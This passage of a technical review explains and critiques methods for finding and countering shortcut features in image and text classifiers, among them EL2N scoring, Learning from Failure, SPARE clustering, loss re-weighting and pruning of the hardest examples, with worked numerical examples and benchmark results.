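Most of the improvement comes from removing images the network has already learned. On a CelebA smile-recognition task with two shortcuts, τ rose from 0.14 with ordinary training to 0.69 with Sebra. These figures measure only whether the groups are in the right order, not whether the ranking within a group is meaningful. On both datasets, the settings were also chosen using a validation set with shortcut labels.

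Kappiyath and colleagues warn that when classes are unbalanced, removing images during Sebra's ranking can make the imbalance worse as training goes on, until the ranking fails. That could be a problem on Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

### Four landbirds

Fazla and Hashemi computed EL2N for Waterbirds images with and without their backgrounds and found that the background can outweigh the bird in these scores. The invented numbers below illustrate how this can happen. They are the probabilities that one network gives the label "landbird" after each of its first four epochs, for four training images that are all correctly labelled "landbird".

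| Image | Bird | Background | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | common | land | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| B | unusual | land | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| C | common | water | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| D | unusual | water | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

For image C at epoch 2, EL2N is √2 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.99. The other scores follow in the same way.

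| Image | EL2N, epoch 2 | Misclassified, epoch 2 | Average loss, epochs 1–4 | First epoch above 0.75 | EL2N, epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | no | 0.06 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.31 | no | 0.26 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.99 | yes | 0.72 | 4 | 0.14 |
| D | 1.27 | yes | 1.70 | not yet | 0.99 |

EL2N at epoch 2, the average loss and the first epoch above 0.75 all give the order A, B, C, D. Misclassification only separates A and B from C and D. The gradient norm would probably give the same order as EL2N, since B could overtake C only if the part of the gradient that EL2N leaves out were more than 3.2 times as large for B as for C. Sebra would also start with A and then B, but it would stop training on each once the model had learned it, so the later probabilities for C and D would differ.

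In this order, both images on land come before both images on water, whatever the bird looks like. By epoch 4, EL2N gives the order A, C, B, D. The network has begun to recognise common birds, and the bird now affects the order more than the background does.

Image C has a high score at epoch 2 because it lacks the shortcut. Image B has a moderate score because its bird is unusual, which could mean two things. The bird might be half hidden by branches, which makes the core feature hard to learn, or it might be in full view but belong to a species that appears only once in the training set. The network could give the same probabilities in both cases, although the right response is different. Training on the half-hidden bird may mainly teach the network about forests, and Mulchandani and Kim remove this kind of image. Removing the rare bird would delete the training set's only example of its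 species.

A mislabelled image can get the same score as D. Suppose a fifth image shows an ordinary duck on a lake but is labelled "landbird" by mistake. If the network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.10 at epoch 2, the image scores 1.27, the same as D. A network that uses only the background would score the two images the same whatever numbers we invented, because both show a lake and are labelled "landbird".

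So a single early score can reflect at least four causes: a missing shortcut, a hard core feature, a rare example and a wrong label. Pruning with a cut-off at epoch 2 also can't remove only B, because deleting from the top removes D and C first and deleting from the bottom removes A first. Tracking the loss for longer helps separate some of the causes. C's loss falls once the network recognises common birds, while the duck's loss should stay high until the network memorises it. But D's loss also stays high, and the probabilities don't distinguish D from the duck.

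### Which end of the ranking to keep

Because a high score has several possible causes, methods treat high-scoring examples differently. Paul and colleagues generally keep them, but when they trained on only 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and it left out more after they randomised 10% of the labels. The images with the very highest scores tended to be blurry, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds. On a dataset with a background shortcut, images with unexpected backgrounds would be among the most valuable.

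Keeping the highest-scoring examples fails when many labels are wrong. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, computed EL2N after 20 epochs, averaged it over ten networks, and deleted images starting with the lowest scores. On datasets with heavy label noise, accuracy collapsed because the wrongly labelled images had the highest scores and were deleted last. Starting with the highest scores instead initially improved accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST it did about as well as a ranking that used knowledge of which labels were wrong.

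| Score | Where it is used | What happens to high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| EL2N and gradient norm | Shrinking clean datasets (Paul and colleagues) | Kept, sometimes without the very highest |
| EL2N | Datasets with many wrong labels (Freese and Theunissen) | Removed first |
| Early misclassification | Just Train Twice | Kept and copied |
| Accumulated loss in a network that relies on the shortcut | Pruning under a strong shortcut (Fazla and Hashemi) | Kept |
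| Accumulated loss in a second network, steered towards the core feature | The same method | Mostly removed, unless the final dataset is small |
| Late position in the ranking | Sebra (Kappiyath and colleagues) | Kept, as examples with few shortcuts |

Kappiyath and colleagues found that mislabelled images and outliers also end up last in Sebra's ranking (last row). They suggest using this to clean a dataset, but they also list sensitivity to label noise among the method's limitations. A user would have to look at the images to tell the mislabelled ones and outliers from the others ranked last.

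Even for one score on one dataset, whether it is better to keep the highest- or lowest-scoring examples can depend on how many are kept. Fazla and Hashemi ran EL2N on MetaShift, a set of 1,800 cat and dog photographs in which the indoor or outdoor setting is the shortcut. Keeping the highest-scoring 10% gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.2%, compared with 53.5% for the lowest-scoring 10%. Keeping 20% gave 77.6% for the highest scorers and 52.8% for the lowest. The 35.2% varied widely between runs, so its exact value means little. A plausible explanation is that the top 180 images contain too few ordinary cats and dogs to learn from, while the top 360 contain enough.

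### Choosing the scoring epoch

Before training, a network's parameters are random and contain no information about the labels, so its average gradient norm cannot depend on whether a label is right or surprising. The original version of Paul and colleagues' paper nevertheless reported that gradient norms computed at this point were good enough for pruning. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, reproduced most of the paper but not this result, which turned out to come from a software bug. The corrected version reports that scores computed before training perform poorly. Shortly after training starts, the scores contain some signal, but it is small compared with the differences between runs.

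Scoring too late is as bad as scoring too early. Once the network fits every training image, there are no misclassified images to find. EL2N still ranks the images at that stage, but the loss is close to zero for almost all of them. Two images at q = 0.999 and q = 0.998 score 0.001 and 0.003, and a difference that small may only reflect which image the network memorised more firmly.

The simplest way to choose a point in between is to fix an epoch, such as the 10 or 20 out of 200 that Paul and colleagues used. Such numbers don't transfer well. Using pretrained networks on Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues took their clusters from epoch 2, while Fazla and Hashemi computed EL2N scores at epoch 30, a tenth of the way through training. How much a network learns in an epoch depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

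A rule based on the loss adapts to the speed of training. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification (2024)* stops training to take measurements when the median training loss has fallen by about 95%, because the model should by then have learned the simple patterns without yet relying on memorisation. The rule was made for predicting memorisation in text models, not for finding shortcuts. On Waterbirds, 95% of the images are aligned, so the median loss would be that of an aligned image. If it fell from 0.69 to 0.035, the network would give that image's label a probability of 0.97, while most conflicting images could still have a high loss. The rule looks less suitable for a weak shortcut. In the basic eyeglasses task of Mulchandani and Kim, most images don't carry the shortcut, so the median doesn't show whether the network has learned it.

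Accumulated loss and Sebra don't require choosing a single epoch, but accumulated loss needs a last epoch for the sum, and Sebra needs a threshold for q.

Pretraining changes when the scores are useful. A pretrained network only has to connect its existing features to the new labels, while a network with random parameters has to build those features first. This would explain why Yang and colleagues' clusters formed later in a network with random parameters. Paul and colleagues' figures of 10 and 20 epochs also come from networks with random parameters, but on different data, so we can't tell from them how much of the delay is due to the starting point. A pretrained network may also fit the conflicting images sooner, in which case the useful period would end earlier as well as start earlier.

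Averaging over several runs may also help less with pretrained networks. Paul and colleagues suggest that averaging works by removing the influence of any particular set of parameters. Networks that start from the same pretrained parameters differ at first only in their new output layer, so averaging will not remove the effect of pretraining on which examples are easy or hard.

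## Down-weighting by early clusters and by a biased model

A method that identifies which training images a network finds easy because of a shortcut also needs a rule for how much less those images should count. Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues, introduced one of the first such rules, and it has no scoring epoch. It trains two networks side by side on the same batches, a biased network that is supposed to rely on the shortcut and a debiased network that is supposed to avoid it. Each image's weight in the debiased network's loss depends on the current losses of both networks, so the weights change throughout training.

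### Keeping one network biased

An ordinary network would make a good biased network only for a while. It would eventually memorise the conflicting images, and its losses would then no longer single them out. To delay this, Nam and colleagues replace the usual loss, −log q, where q is the probability of the correct label, with the generalised cross-entropy:

GCE = (1 − q^γ) / γ

γ lies between 0 and 1, and as it approaches 0 the loss approaches −log q. The gradient for each image is the ordinary gradient multiplied by q^γ. With two classes, an image at q = 0.1 has nine times the effect of an image at q = 0.9 in ordinary training, but about 1.9 times the effect under the new loss with γ = 0.7. The network therefore corrects its mistakes on conflicting images more slowly and keeps using the shortcut for longer. Sebra's weight, q^(1/β), has the same form and a similar purpose.

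The debiased network trains on ordinary cross-entropy, with each image's loss multiplied by a measure of relative difficulty:

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

Here ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and debiased networks on that image. At the start of training the two losses are similar, so every weight is about 0.5. Suppose that a little later, for a landbird on land, the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and the debiased network gives it 0.80. The losses are 0.05 and 0.22, and W is 0.19. For a landbird on water, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50, W is 0.77, about four times the weight of the image on land.

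This weighting can still favour mislabelled examples. If a duck on a lake is mislabelled as a landbird, neither network should at first give "landbird" a high probability, so the duck's weight will be around 0.5. That is well above the 0.19 of the landbird on land, and it moves towards 1 if the debiased network memorises the wrong label.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on the digit and object tasks where the shortcut had badly hurt performance, using the same balanced test sets.

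| Aligned share of training images | Coloured MNIST, ordinary | Coloured MNIST, Learning from Failure | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 17.9% | 31.7% |

The improvement on Coloured MNIST grew as conflicting images became rarer. At 99%, the method also did better than group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the worst group's loss. Group DRO reached 71.3% on the digits and 32.1% on the objects.

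Debiasing makes the network less accurate on aligned images. Nam and colleagues report accuracy both on the whole test set and on conflicting images alone, and since one test image in ten is aligned, the accuracy on aligned images can be calculated from these figures. With 99% aligned training images, accuracy on conflicting digits rose from 44.8% to 74.2%, while accuracy on aligned digits fell from nearly 100% to about 72%. A network that ignored colour would do equally well on both, and this one nearly does. On the object task, accuracy after debiasing is 40% on conflicting images and 58% on aligned ones, so that network still relies somewhat on the distortion.

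### A network too simple for the task

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) keep a model biased by making it too small to learn the real task, instead of changing its loss. They reason that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so any example a very simple model can classify confidently is suspect.

The small network has one convolutional layer of four 3×3-pixel filters, followed by a classification layer. Its activation function is linear, so the network is a linear classifier. According to the theory of early training, a large network behaves much like a linear model in its first steps. The same images could therefore be easy for a small network trained to completion and a large one stopped early, though the theory does not guarantee this for photographs.

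After the small network has trained, each image gets the weight

w_i = 1 − p(y_i | x_i)

where p(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the small network gives the correct label. With two classes, this is the EL2N formula divided by √2. An image that the small network classifies with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and an image at 0.60 has a weight of 0.40. The large network then trains on the weighted losses. Dagaev and colleagues divide the weights in each batch by their sum, so only the ratios within a batch matter.

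Dagaev and colleagues added their own shortcuts to the images in pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. One shortcut was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The other was a faint mask of random noise, different for each class. In both cases, only 30% of a class's training images carried the shortcut. They trained networks on all 45 pairs of classes, ten times each, and tested them on images with their own class's shortcut, with the other class's shortcut and with no shortcut.

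Weighting made the large network more accurate on images with the other class's shortcut and slightly less accurate on images with the usual one. The choice of network used to compute the weights mattered a great deal. Dagaev and colleagues tried to tell from an image's weight alone whether the image contained the coloured line. They succeeded for 91.5% of images with weights from the small network, but for only 70.0% with weights from a ResNet-56, the same architecture as the large network. Always answering "no shortcut" would have done just as well, since 70% of the images had none, so the ResNet-56 weights were useless for this purpose. The likely reason is that a large network trained to completion fits nearly all its training images, with or without the line.

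If the small network does almost as well as a large one on a supposedly difficult task, the dataset may contain a shortcut. On a version of Coloured MNIST, the small model's accuracy was only 2.9 percentage points below that of a ResNet-56. The ResNet-56 scored 99.9% on coloured digits, but 38.4% on digits without the added colours.

These conditions favour a linear model, because a red line in a fixed position is very easy to detect from raw pixels, while a forest, which looks different in every photograph, is much harder to recognise. The weights also down-weight any image whose core feature is simple. Dagaev and colleagues expected this, and so predicted slightly lower accuracy on images without a shortcut.

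### Clustering the early outputs

SPARE, a method by Yang and colleagues, takes its signal from one or two epochs of ordinary training and uses neither a special loss nor a smaller model.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for one or two epochs.
2. Run it over the training set and collect its outputs, separately for each class.
3. Group the outputs in each class into clusters, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score.
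4. Give each image a sampling probability proportional to (1 / size of its cluster)^λ.
5. Carry on training in the ordinary way, but draw the images for each batch with these probabilities.

Step 3 relies on the result that a shortcut separates the outputs within a class early in training. The weights depend only on cluster size, so nobody has to know, for example, that the small cluster of landbirds consists of pictures with water in them.

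The silhouette score measures how well separated a set of clusters is. For one image, let a be the average distance from its output to the other outputs in its cluster, and b the average distance to the outputs in the nearest other cluster. The image's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). The average over all images is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. To choose the number of clusters, one can compute this average for two, three and so on, and keep the number with the highest score.

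The score is undefined for a single cluster, because b cannot be computed without a second one. A method that relies on the score alone will therefore split every class, even one with no shortcut. The small cluster in such a class might contain birds in unusual poses or images with wrong labels, and SPARE would sample those more often.

The silhouette score can also help to set λ. The *group inference* module of SpuCo, a software package from the same laboratory, sets λ to 2 for clusters that score below a threshold, which is 0.9 by default. Less clearly separated clusters therefore lead to stronger re-weighting.

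Yang and colleagues leave open whether the network keeps its parameters between steps 4 and 5 or returns to its initial ones. SpuCo's *Overview* treats group inference and the training that follows as separate stages, which is compatible with either. If the network keeps its parameters, SPARE is a single run that changes its sampling after the second epoch, and the network begins the second stage with some reliance on the background. If it starts again, SPARE is a two-stage pipeline with a very short first stage. The difference in computing time is an epoch or two, but anyone reproducing the results would have to choose.

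### What the exponent does

Suppose the clusters matched the true groups exactly. The landbirds would then form one cluster of 3,498 images on land and another of 184 on water. Each image in a cluster of size m is drawn with probability proportional to 1/m^λ, so an image in the small cluster is drawn (3,498 / 184)^λ times as often as one in the large cluster. A cluster's total share of the draws is proportional to m^(1−λ), so the small cluster gets (3,498 / 184)^(λ−1) times as many draws as the large one.

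| λ | Draws per image, water relative to land | Share of landbird draws going to images on water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary sampling) | 1 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 19 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 361 | 95.0% |
| 3 | 6,871 | 99.7% |

With λ = 1, each cluster gets half the draws, and the background no longer predicts the bird. Yang and colleagues set λ to 3 on Waterbirds, which would give the small cluster of landbirds on water about 361 times the draws of the large cluster of landbirds on land. In an epoch of 4,795 draws, split evenly between the two classes, the 3,498 landbirds on land would get about seven draws in total, and each landbird on water would be drawn about 13 times.

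The same thing would happen to the waterbirds, whose clusters have almost the same ratio (1,057 to 56). Nearly every landbird in the sample would be on water and nearly every waterbird on land. The shortcut would be reversed and at least as strong as before. A network trained on this sample should learn that water means "landbird" and then fail on the ordinary images.

SPARE avoided this failure. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.6%, which would be hard to explain if its clusters were perfect. More plausibly, the small clusters also contained many aligned images. If, for example, the small landbird cluster held all 184 landbirds on water and 500 of those on land, it would have 684 images and the large cluster 2,998. Images on water would then make up only 13% of the landbird draws with λ = 1, and 26% with λ = 3.

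So a high λ compensates for impure clusters, which explains SpuCo's rule, but the compensation has a limit. In this example, 27% of the small cluster is on water, so no value of λ can raise the share of draws on water above 27%. A high λ can also do more damage when the clusters are better, so the right value depends on their quality. Improving the clustering on Waterbirds while leaving λ at 3 could produce a worse classifier.

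Yang and colleagues normalise the probabilities within each class, which also matters more at a high λ. Landbirds and waterbirds then have the same total probability, so the method corrects the imbalance between classes as well as between backgrounds. Pooling the classes before normalising, still with perfect clusters and λ = 3, would make about 92% of draws waterbirds, because the smallest cluster consists of waterbirds.

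### Accuracy on the benchmarks

The results on two of the four benchmarks are directly comparable with the figures Liu and colleagues published for earlier methods. All numbers below are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Group labels for the training set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 86.7% | 81.1% |
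| Group DRO | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| SPARE | no | 91.6% | 90.3% |

The SPARE figures come from Yang and colleagues and the rest from Liu and colleagues, so differences of a point or two between SPARE and group DRO mean little. SPARE's lead over Just Train Twice, 4.9 points on Waterbirds and 9.2 on CelebA, is too large to dismiss for that reason. It is surprising that clusters from the first epochs do as well as true group labels. Part of the reason may be that group DRO concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, while SPARE sets its sampling probabilities once.

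On Coloured MNIST, where colour alone would give 0% on the worst group, SPARE reached 83.0%.

UrbanCars is a harder test because a method can remove one shortcut and leave the other in place. A class of 4,000 cars has about 3,610 images in which both the background and the second object match the class, 190 in which only the background conflicts, 190 in which only the object conflicts, and 10 in which both do. If the clustering finds only the background, it splits the class into 3,800 images whose background matches and 200 whose background conflicts, and λ = 1 gives each group half the draws. The object still matches the class in 95% of the images in both groups, so the network can rely on the object instead. The 10 hardest images, in which both conflict, get 2.5% of the draws.

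If the clustering finds all four groups, each gets a quarter of the draws and neither shortcut predicts the class. Each of the ten images would then be drawn about 100 times per epoch, which could lead the network to memorise them. The early outputs may not separate four groups, though, because an ordinary network learns the background well before the object, so clusters from the first epochs may mostly reflect the background.

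Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on UrbanCars, compared with the 20.0% that *Peel, Don't Whack* gives for ordinary training. But their paper is not consistent about this result. It also gives SPARE's accuracy as 96.6% on data like the training set, with a drop of 8.9 points when both shortcuts mislead, which would make 87.7%. The two results could be compatible if the drop is an average over urban and country cars, because worst-group accuracy takes the lower of the two. But then the other class would have to reach 98.5% when both shortcuts mislead, which is higher than the 96.6% on data like the training set. Either figure is a large improvement over ordinary training, though its size is unclear.

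### Choosing the epoch with group labels

SPARE needs no group labels for the training images, but for the benchmark runs, Yang and colleagues chose the scoring epoch using a validation set with group labels. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), which proposes a competing method, objects that SPARE and a similar method called DeDiER need group information during validation to tune their settings and decide when to score the examples.

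The same is true of Just Train Twice, so the comparison between the two is still fair, and a small labelled set can be enough. But a person who labels even a hundred images by background must already suspect that the background is a shortcut. A method tuned this way addresses a known shortcut and has not yet been shown to work on an unknown one.

The silhouette score needs no group labels, so it can help somewhat in choosing the scoring epoch. But a high score means only that the outputs form distinct clusters, which could reflect a real difference within the class, such as that between ducks and gulls.

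Yang and colleagues also applied SPARE to Restricted ImageNet, which merges part of ImageNet into nine broad animal classes. This is closer to what practitioners face, because the dataset has no group labels. Without them, anyone using the method has to choose the scoring epoch in some other way, or first inspect the clusters and work out what the shortcut is.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

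A re-weighted loss has the form Σ w_i ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the loss on image i and w_i is its weight. If a model cannot fit every image, the weights determine which images it fits poorly. A large network may be able to fit them all, in which case every loss is close to zero and so is the sum, for any finite weights.

The updates from an image also shrink once the network has memorised it, even if its weight is large. With two classes, an image's effect on the network is proportional to its weight times 1 − q. If a landbird on water has a weight of 19, its effect is 17.1 while q is 0.1. After the network has memorised the image and q has reached 0.999, its effect is 0.019, about the same as that of an unweighted image at q = 0.98.

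Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training keeps changing the network. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, summarise earlier theory that gradient descent tends towards the same classifier with or without loss weights, the one that leaves the widest margin around the training examples. But researchers have proved this only in limited settings, and even in a linear model convergence is exponentially slow, so a real run may stop long before the weights lose all their influence.

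Zhao and Thrampoulidis study what the weights do before that point. They replace the network with a much simpler model, a linear classifier trained with squared error on features that training can adjust freely for each example. Half of the classes are large and half are small, and R is the number of examples in a large class divided by the number in a small one.

In this model, the network learns distinctions one at a time: first between the large classes, then between large and small ones, and last between the small classes. The delay between the first and the last, as a multiple of the time the first one takes, is

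without weights: √R − 1

with weights: √2 × √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1

The weights are inversely proportional to the square root of the class size. For R = 10, they reduce the delay from 2.16 to 0.13. They also keep the delay from ever exceeding 0.41, whereas without them it grows without limit as the imbalance gets worse. Re-weighting changes the order in which the model learns things but leaves its final outputs identical.

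Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order when they trained a three-layer convolutional network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. In ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare ones from each other only at step 183. With weighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The choice of digits affected the timing, but weighting sped up learning of the rare classes in every combination they tried.

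This analysis does not address shortcuts directly. Its rare groups are whole classes, which the class labels identify, whereas in a shortcut problem the class labels don't show which images conflict with the shortcut. The proof covers only squared loss and the fit to the training data, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave other loss functions and test accuracy during training to future work. The argument that a flexible network can drive the loss on every training example to zero still applies to shortcuts, because it doesn't depend on how the example weights were chosen.

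This means that the benefit of down-weighting has to come from the path training takes. A network that sees a balanced sample from the third epoch on may learn to recognise birds before it has memorised the exceptions, and keep that ability afterwards. Early stopping and a strong penalty on large parameters preserve this benefit because both prevent the network from fitting every image. Just Train Twice and group DRO also depend on such measures. Another remedy, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis credit to Kini and colleagues, is to adjust the network's outputs for each class inside the loss instead of multiplying the loss by a weight.

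An extreme weight can avoid the problem in practice. If the clusters on Waterbirds were perfect and λ were 3, the network would make only about 2,000 draws from the 3,498 images of landbirds on land, even in 300 epochs. More than half of those images would never be drawn, so the network could not fit them, and the down-weighting would in effect prune them at random.

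## Pruning the hardest examples when the shortcut is weak

Down-weighting relies on the network treating images with the shortcut differently from other images early in training. The network hardly does this in the basic version of Mulchandani and Kim's eyeglasses task. A tenth of the men and none of the women wear glasses, so glasses always indicate a man, but the network has to recognise the other 90% of the men in some other way.

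Even the weak shortcut does harm. A network trained with no glasses in its data was accurate on women with glasses, but accuracy on them fell sharply when a tenth of the men in the training set wore glasses.

Mulchandani and Kim tried to find the men with glasses much as Just Train Twice finds conflicting examples. They trained a network with a strong penalty on large parameters and, after one or two epochs, compared its accuracy on training images with and without the shortcut. The two kinds of image were easy to tell apart on the hair-colour task that Liu and colleagues used, but not on the eyeglasses task, even when half the men wore glasses. Mulchandani and Kim call a shortcut identifiable if the network's behaviour shows which images carry it, and unidentifiable otherwise.

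The simplified model of Yang and colleagues may explain why glasses are so hard to detect. On Waterbirds, the background separates the early outputs of landbirds on land from those of landbirds on water by 0.90 times the background's squared magnitude. If the male and female classes are the same size, men with glasses make up 5% of the training set, so glasses shift a man's output by only 0.05 times their squared magnitude. That magnitude is probably also smaller, because glasses cover far fewer pixels than a forest. Other differences between faces can easily hide such a small shift.

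"Unidentifiable" here means unidentifiable from a network's early behaviour. Someone who suspects that glasses are the problem can still look through the photographs for them, but that doesn't help when nobody has thought of glasses.

### A line in 100 photographs

Mulchandani and Kim planted a weak shortcut in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, to find out which images a model learns it from. The shortcut was a vertical line down the middle of the image, made by setting one colour channel to its maximum value along the line.

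1. Train a small image network, a ResNet-20, on the original photographs and compute each image's EL2N score after epoch 10. No image has the line yet, so the score reflects only how hard the photograph itself is to classify.
2. Pick one class and add the line to either its 100 lowest-scoring images or its 100 highest-scoring ones.
3. Train a ResNet-20 on the altered training set for 160 epochs.
4. Add the line to every test image of a different class, and count how many of them the network assigns to the class that had the line in training.

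The 100 images are 2% of their class and 0.2% of the training set. Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment with three sizes of line.

The network misclassified almost every test image with the line when the hardest 100 training images had it, but almost none when the easiest 100 had it, even with the largest line.

The network initially learned the shortcut from the easy images, misclassifying many of the test images in the first half of training but few in the second. When the line was in hard images, the misclassification rate stayed level or rose in the second half. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its initial value at epoch 80, halfway through training, which may partly explain the timing of the change. But the schedule was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the results ended up so different.

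The earlier paper *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes experiments that planted small patterns in as few as one, three or five training examples of a class, and concludes that networks learn rare shortcuts. Mulchandani and Kim add that the choice of examples can matter as much as their number.

### Why hard images teach more

A plausible explanation is the size of each image's effect on the network, which is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At the start of training, q is about the same for every image, so the line has a similar effect wherever it appears. Suppose a few epochs later q is 0.95 for the easy images and 0.20 for the hard ones. The combined effect of the 100 easy images is then 100 × 0.05 = 5, while that of the 100 hard images is 100 × 0.80 = 80, or 16 times as much.

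Meanwhile, the network keeps getting better at recognising the objects themselves from the images that have no line. In the easy case, this evidence eventually outweighs the line. The network may still associate the line with its class, because the line never appears in another class and so no training image contradicts the association.

Hard images may also teach the mistake more directly. Suppose the line appears on cars, and one of the hard cars looks like a truck. To label this image correctly, the network can learn to give the line more weight than the truck-like appearance, which would lead it to misclassify a real truck with a line. A typical car with a line wouldn't teach it to do this. In NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, a press release from the researchers' university, Kim similarly says that the hardest examples can be noisy and ambiguous,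 which makes them the most likely to force a network to rely on irrelevant information.

Mulchandani and Kim also planted the line in groups of 100 images at different points between the easiest and the hardest. The hardest few groups had by far the largest effect, and they report that reliance on the shortcut grows faster than linearly with difficulty. But the difficulty axis of their graph runs from 0 to 50, and a class of 5,000 images contains 50 groups of 100, which suggests that the axis shows a group's position in the ranking rather than its EL2N score. If EL2N scores rise steeply towards the end of the ranking, reliance could be roughly proportional to the score and still produce this curve.

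### The same test on text

Mulchandani and Kim ran a similar experiment on MultiNLI, using BERT, a pretrained language model. They removed every training example that contained a negation word, which left 191,504 sentence pairs, including 57,498 contradictions. They then added "never" to the end of either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest contradictions. To test the model, they added "never" to pairs from the other two classes and measured accuracy on the class where the model did worse.

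| Training examples with "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

The 100 examples are only 0.17% of the contradictions, but putting "never" in the hardest ones makes the model misclassify almost every test pair in the worst group. This is strong evidence that the effect isn't specific to images or to a planted line.

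It also shows that easy examples do some harm. Adding "never" to the easiest contradictions lowered accuracy by 12.2 points, a little under a fifth of the 66.4 points lost with the hardest ones. This contradicts Mulchandani and Kim's conclusion that examples with simple core features do not contribute to the shortcut.

Adding "never" can also change a sentence's meaning, and with it the pair's correct label. Some of the altered training pairs may no longer be contradictions, and some of the test pairs may have become contradictions. This could partly explain why the model got a third of the worst group wrong even without "never" in its training data. It doesn't explain the gap between 55.22% and 1.04%, unless adding "never" changed the correct labels of hard training pairs much more often than those of easy ones.

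### Removing men with glasses

In a real dataset, a weak shortcut would appear in both easy and hard examples. Mulchandani and Kim therefore returned to the eyeglasses task, ranked the examples of men with glasses by EL2N after epoch 10, and deleted an increasing share of them, starting from either the easiest or the hardest.

Deleting the hardest 10% of images considerably improved accuracy on women with glasses, but deleting the easiest 97% did not improve it. The hardest 3% were therefore enough to teach the network the shortcut. Overall test accuracy did not fall much without the hard images, so the network could learn the task without them.

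It is unclear how many photographs this involves, because the paper's main text and appendix describe the dataset differently. In the main text, 10% of the men wear glasses. The appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women without, so 50% of the men wear them. The hardest 3% of men with glasses would be 75 photographs by the appendix's counts, but 15 if only 10% of the 5,000 men wore glasses. The main text also describes the hardest 10% of men with glasses as 1% of the training set, but they would be 2.5% by the appendix's counts and 0.5% if 10% of the men wore glasses.

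The comparison between easy and hard images is still informative if the same data was used for both. But the discrepancy makes it harder to judge how rare the shortcut was, since it would not be rare if half a class shared it.

This test also measures difficulty less cleanly than the CIFAR-10 experiment, because the network computed the scores on images that already contained the glasses. Mulchandani and Kim argue that this makes little difference among images that all carry the shortcut, because the shortcut looks much the same in each. That is reasonable when the shortcut is an identical line in every image, but glasses vary more. Dark sunglasses hide the eyes, so they could make a face harder to classify while also being a more conspicuous shortcut than thin frames. Some of the hardest images might then teach the shortcut partly because of the glasses, not only because of the face.

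### The pruning rule

The deletion test required knowing who wore glasses. The method that Mulchandani and Kim propose for unidentifiable shortcuts does not.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for between one and ten epochs, depending on the dataset.
2. Compute the EL2N score of every training image.
3. Sort the images within each class from the lowest score to the highest.
4. Delete the same share of the highest-scoring images from every class.
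5. Train on the remaining images in the ordinary way.

Sorting within classes prevents the rule from deleting most of a class that happens to be difficult as a whole.

The rule works without group labels because a weak shortcut barely affects the difficulty scores. When Mulchandani and Kim divided the CelebA training images into quarters by difficulty, images with glasses were spread evenly across them. The hardest tenth of the men should therefore include roughly the hardest tenth of the men with glasses, and these images do the most to teach the shortcut.

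The drawback is that most of the deleted images don't contain the shortcut, which here is glasses. In the appendix's version of the dataset, deleting a tenth of each class removes 500 men and 500 women, and about 250 of these 1,000 people wear glasses. If only 10% of the men wore glasses, about 50 of the 1,000 would.

Unlike SPARE or Just Train Twice, this pruning rule also leaves the correlation unchanged. Glasses remain just as common among the men, and no woman in the training set wears them. Yang and colleagues' formula for the first steps of training would predict no benefit from the rule, because the formula omits the differences in difficulty that the rule uses.

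On the eyeglasses task, deleting a small share of the hardest images in each class improved accuracy on women with glasses. Mulchandani and Kim found a similar benefit on Hard ImageNet, using 100 randomly chosen ski photographs and 59 dog-sled photographs with little snow and few trees or people. After they deleted the hardest 4% to 20% of each class, the network labelled fewer dog sleds as skis, but the rates of this error in their graph still lie roughly between 15% and 35%.

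The hardest photographs of men and women probably include many people whose appearance is unusual for their label. Pruning these photographs could also make the classifier worse at recognising similar people. Mulchandani and Kim report overall accuracy and accuracy on women with glasses, but neither would necessarily show this decline.

### When the hardest examples conflict with the shortcut

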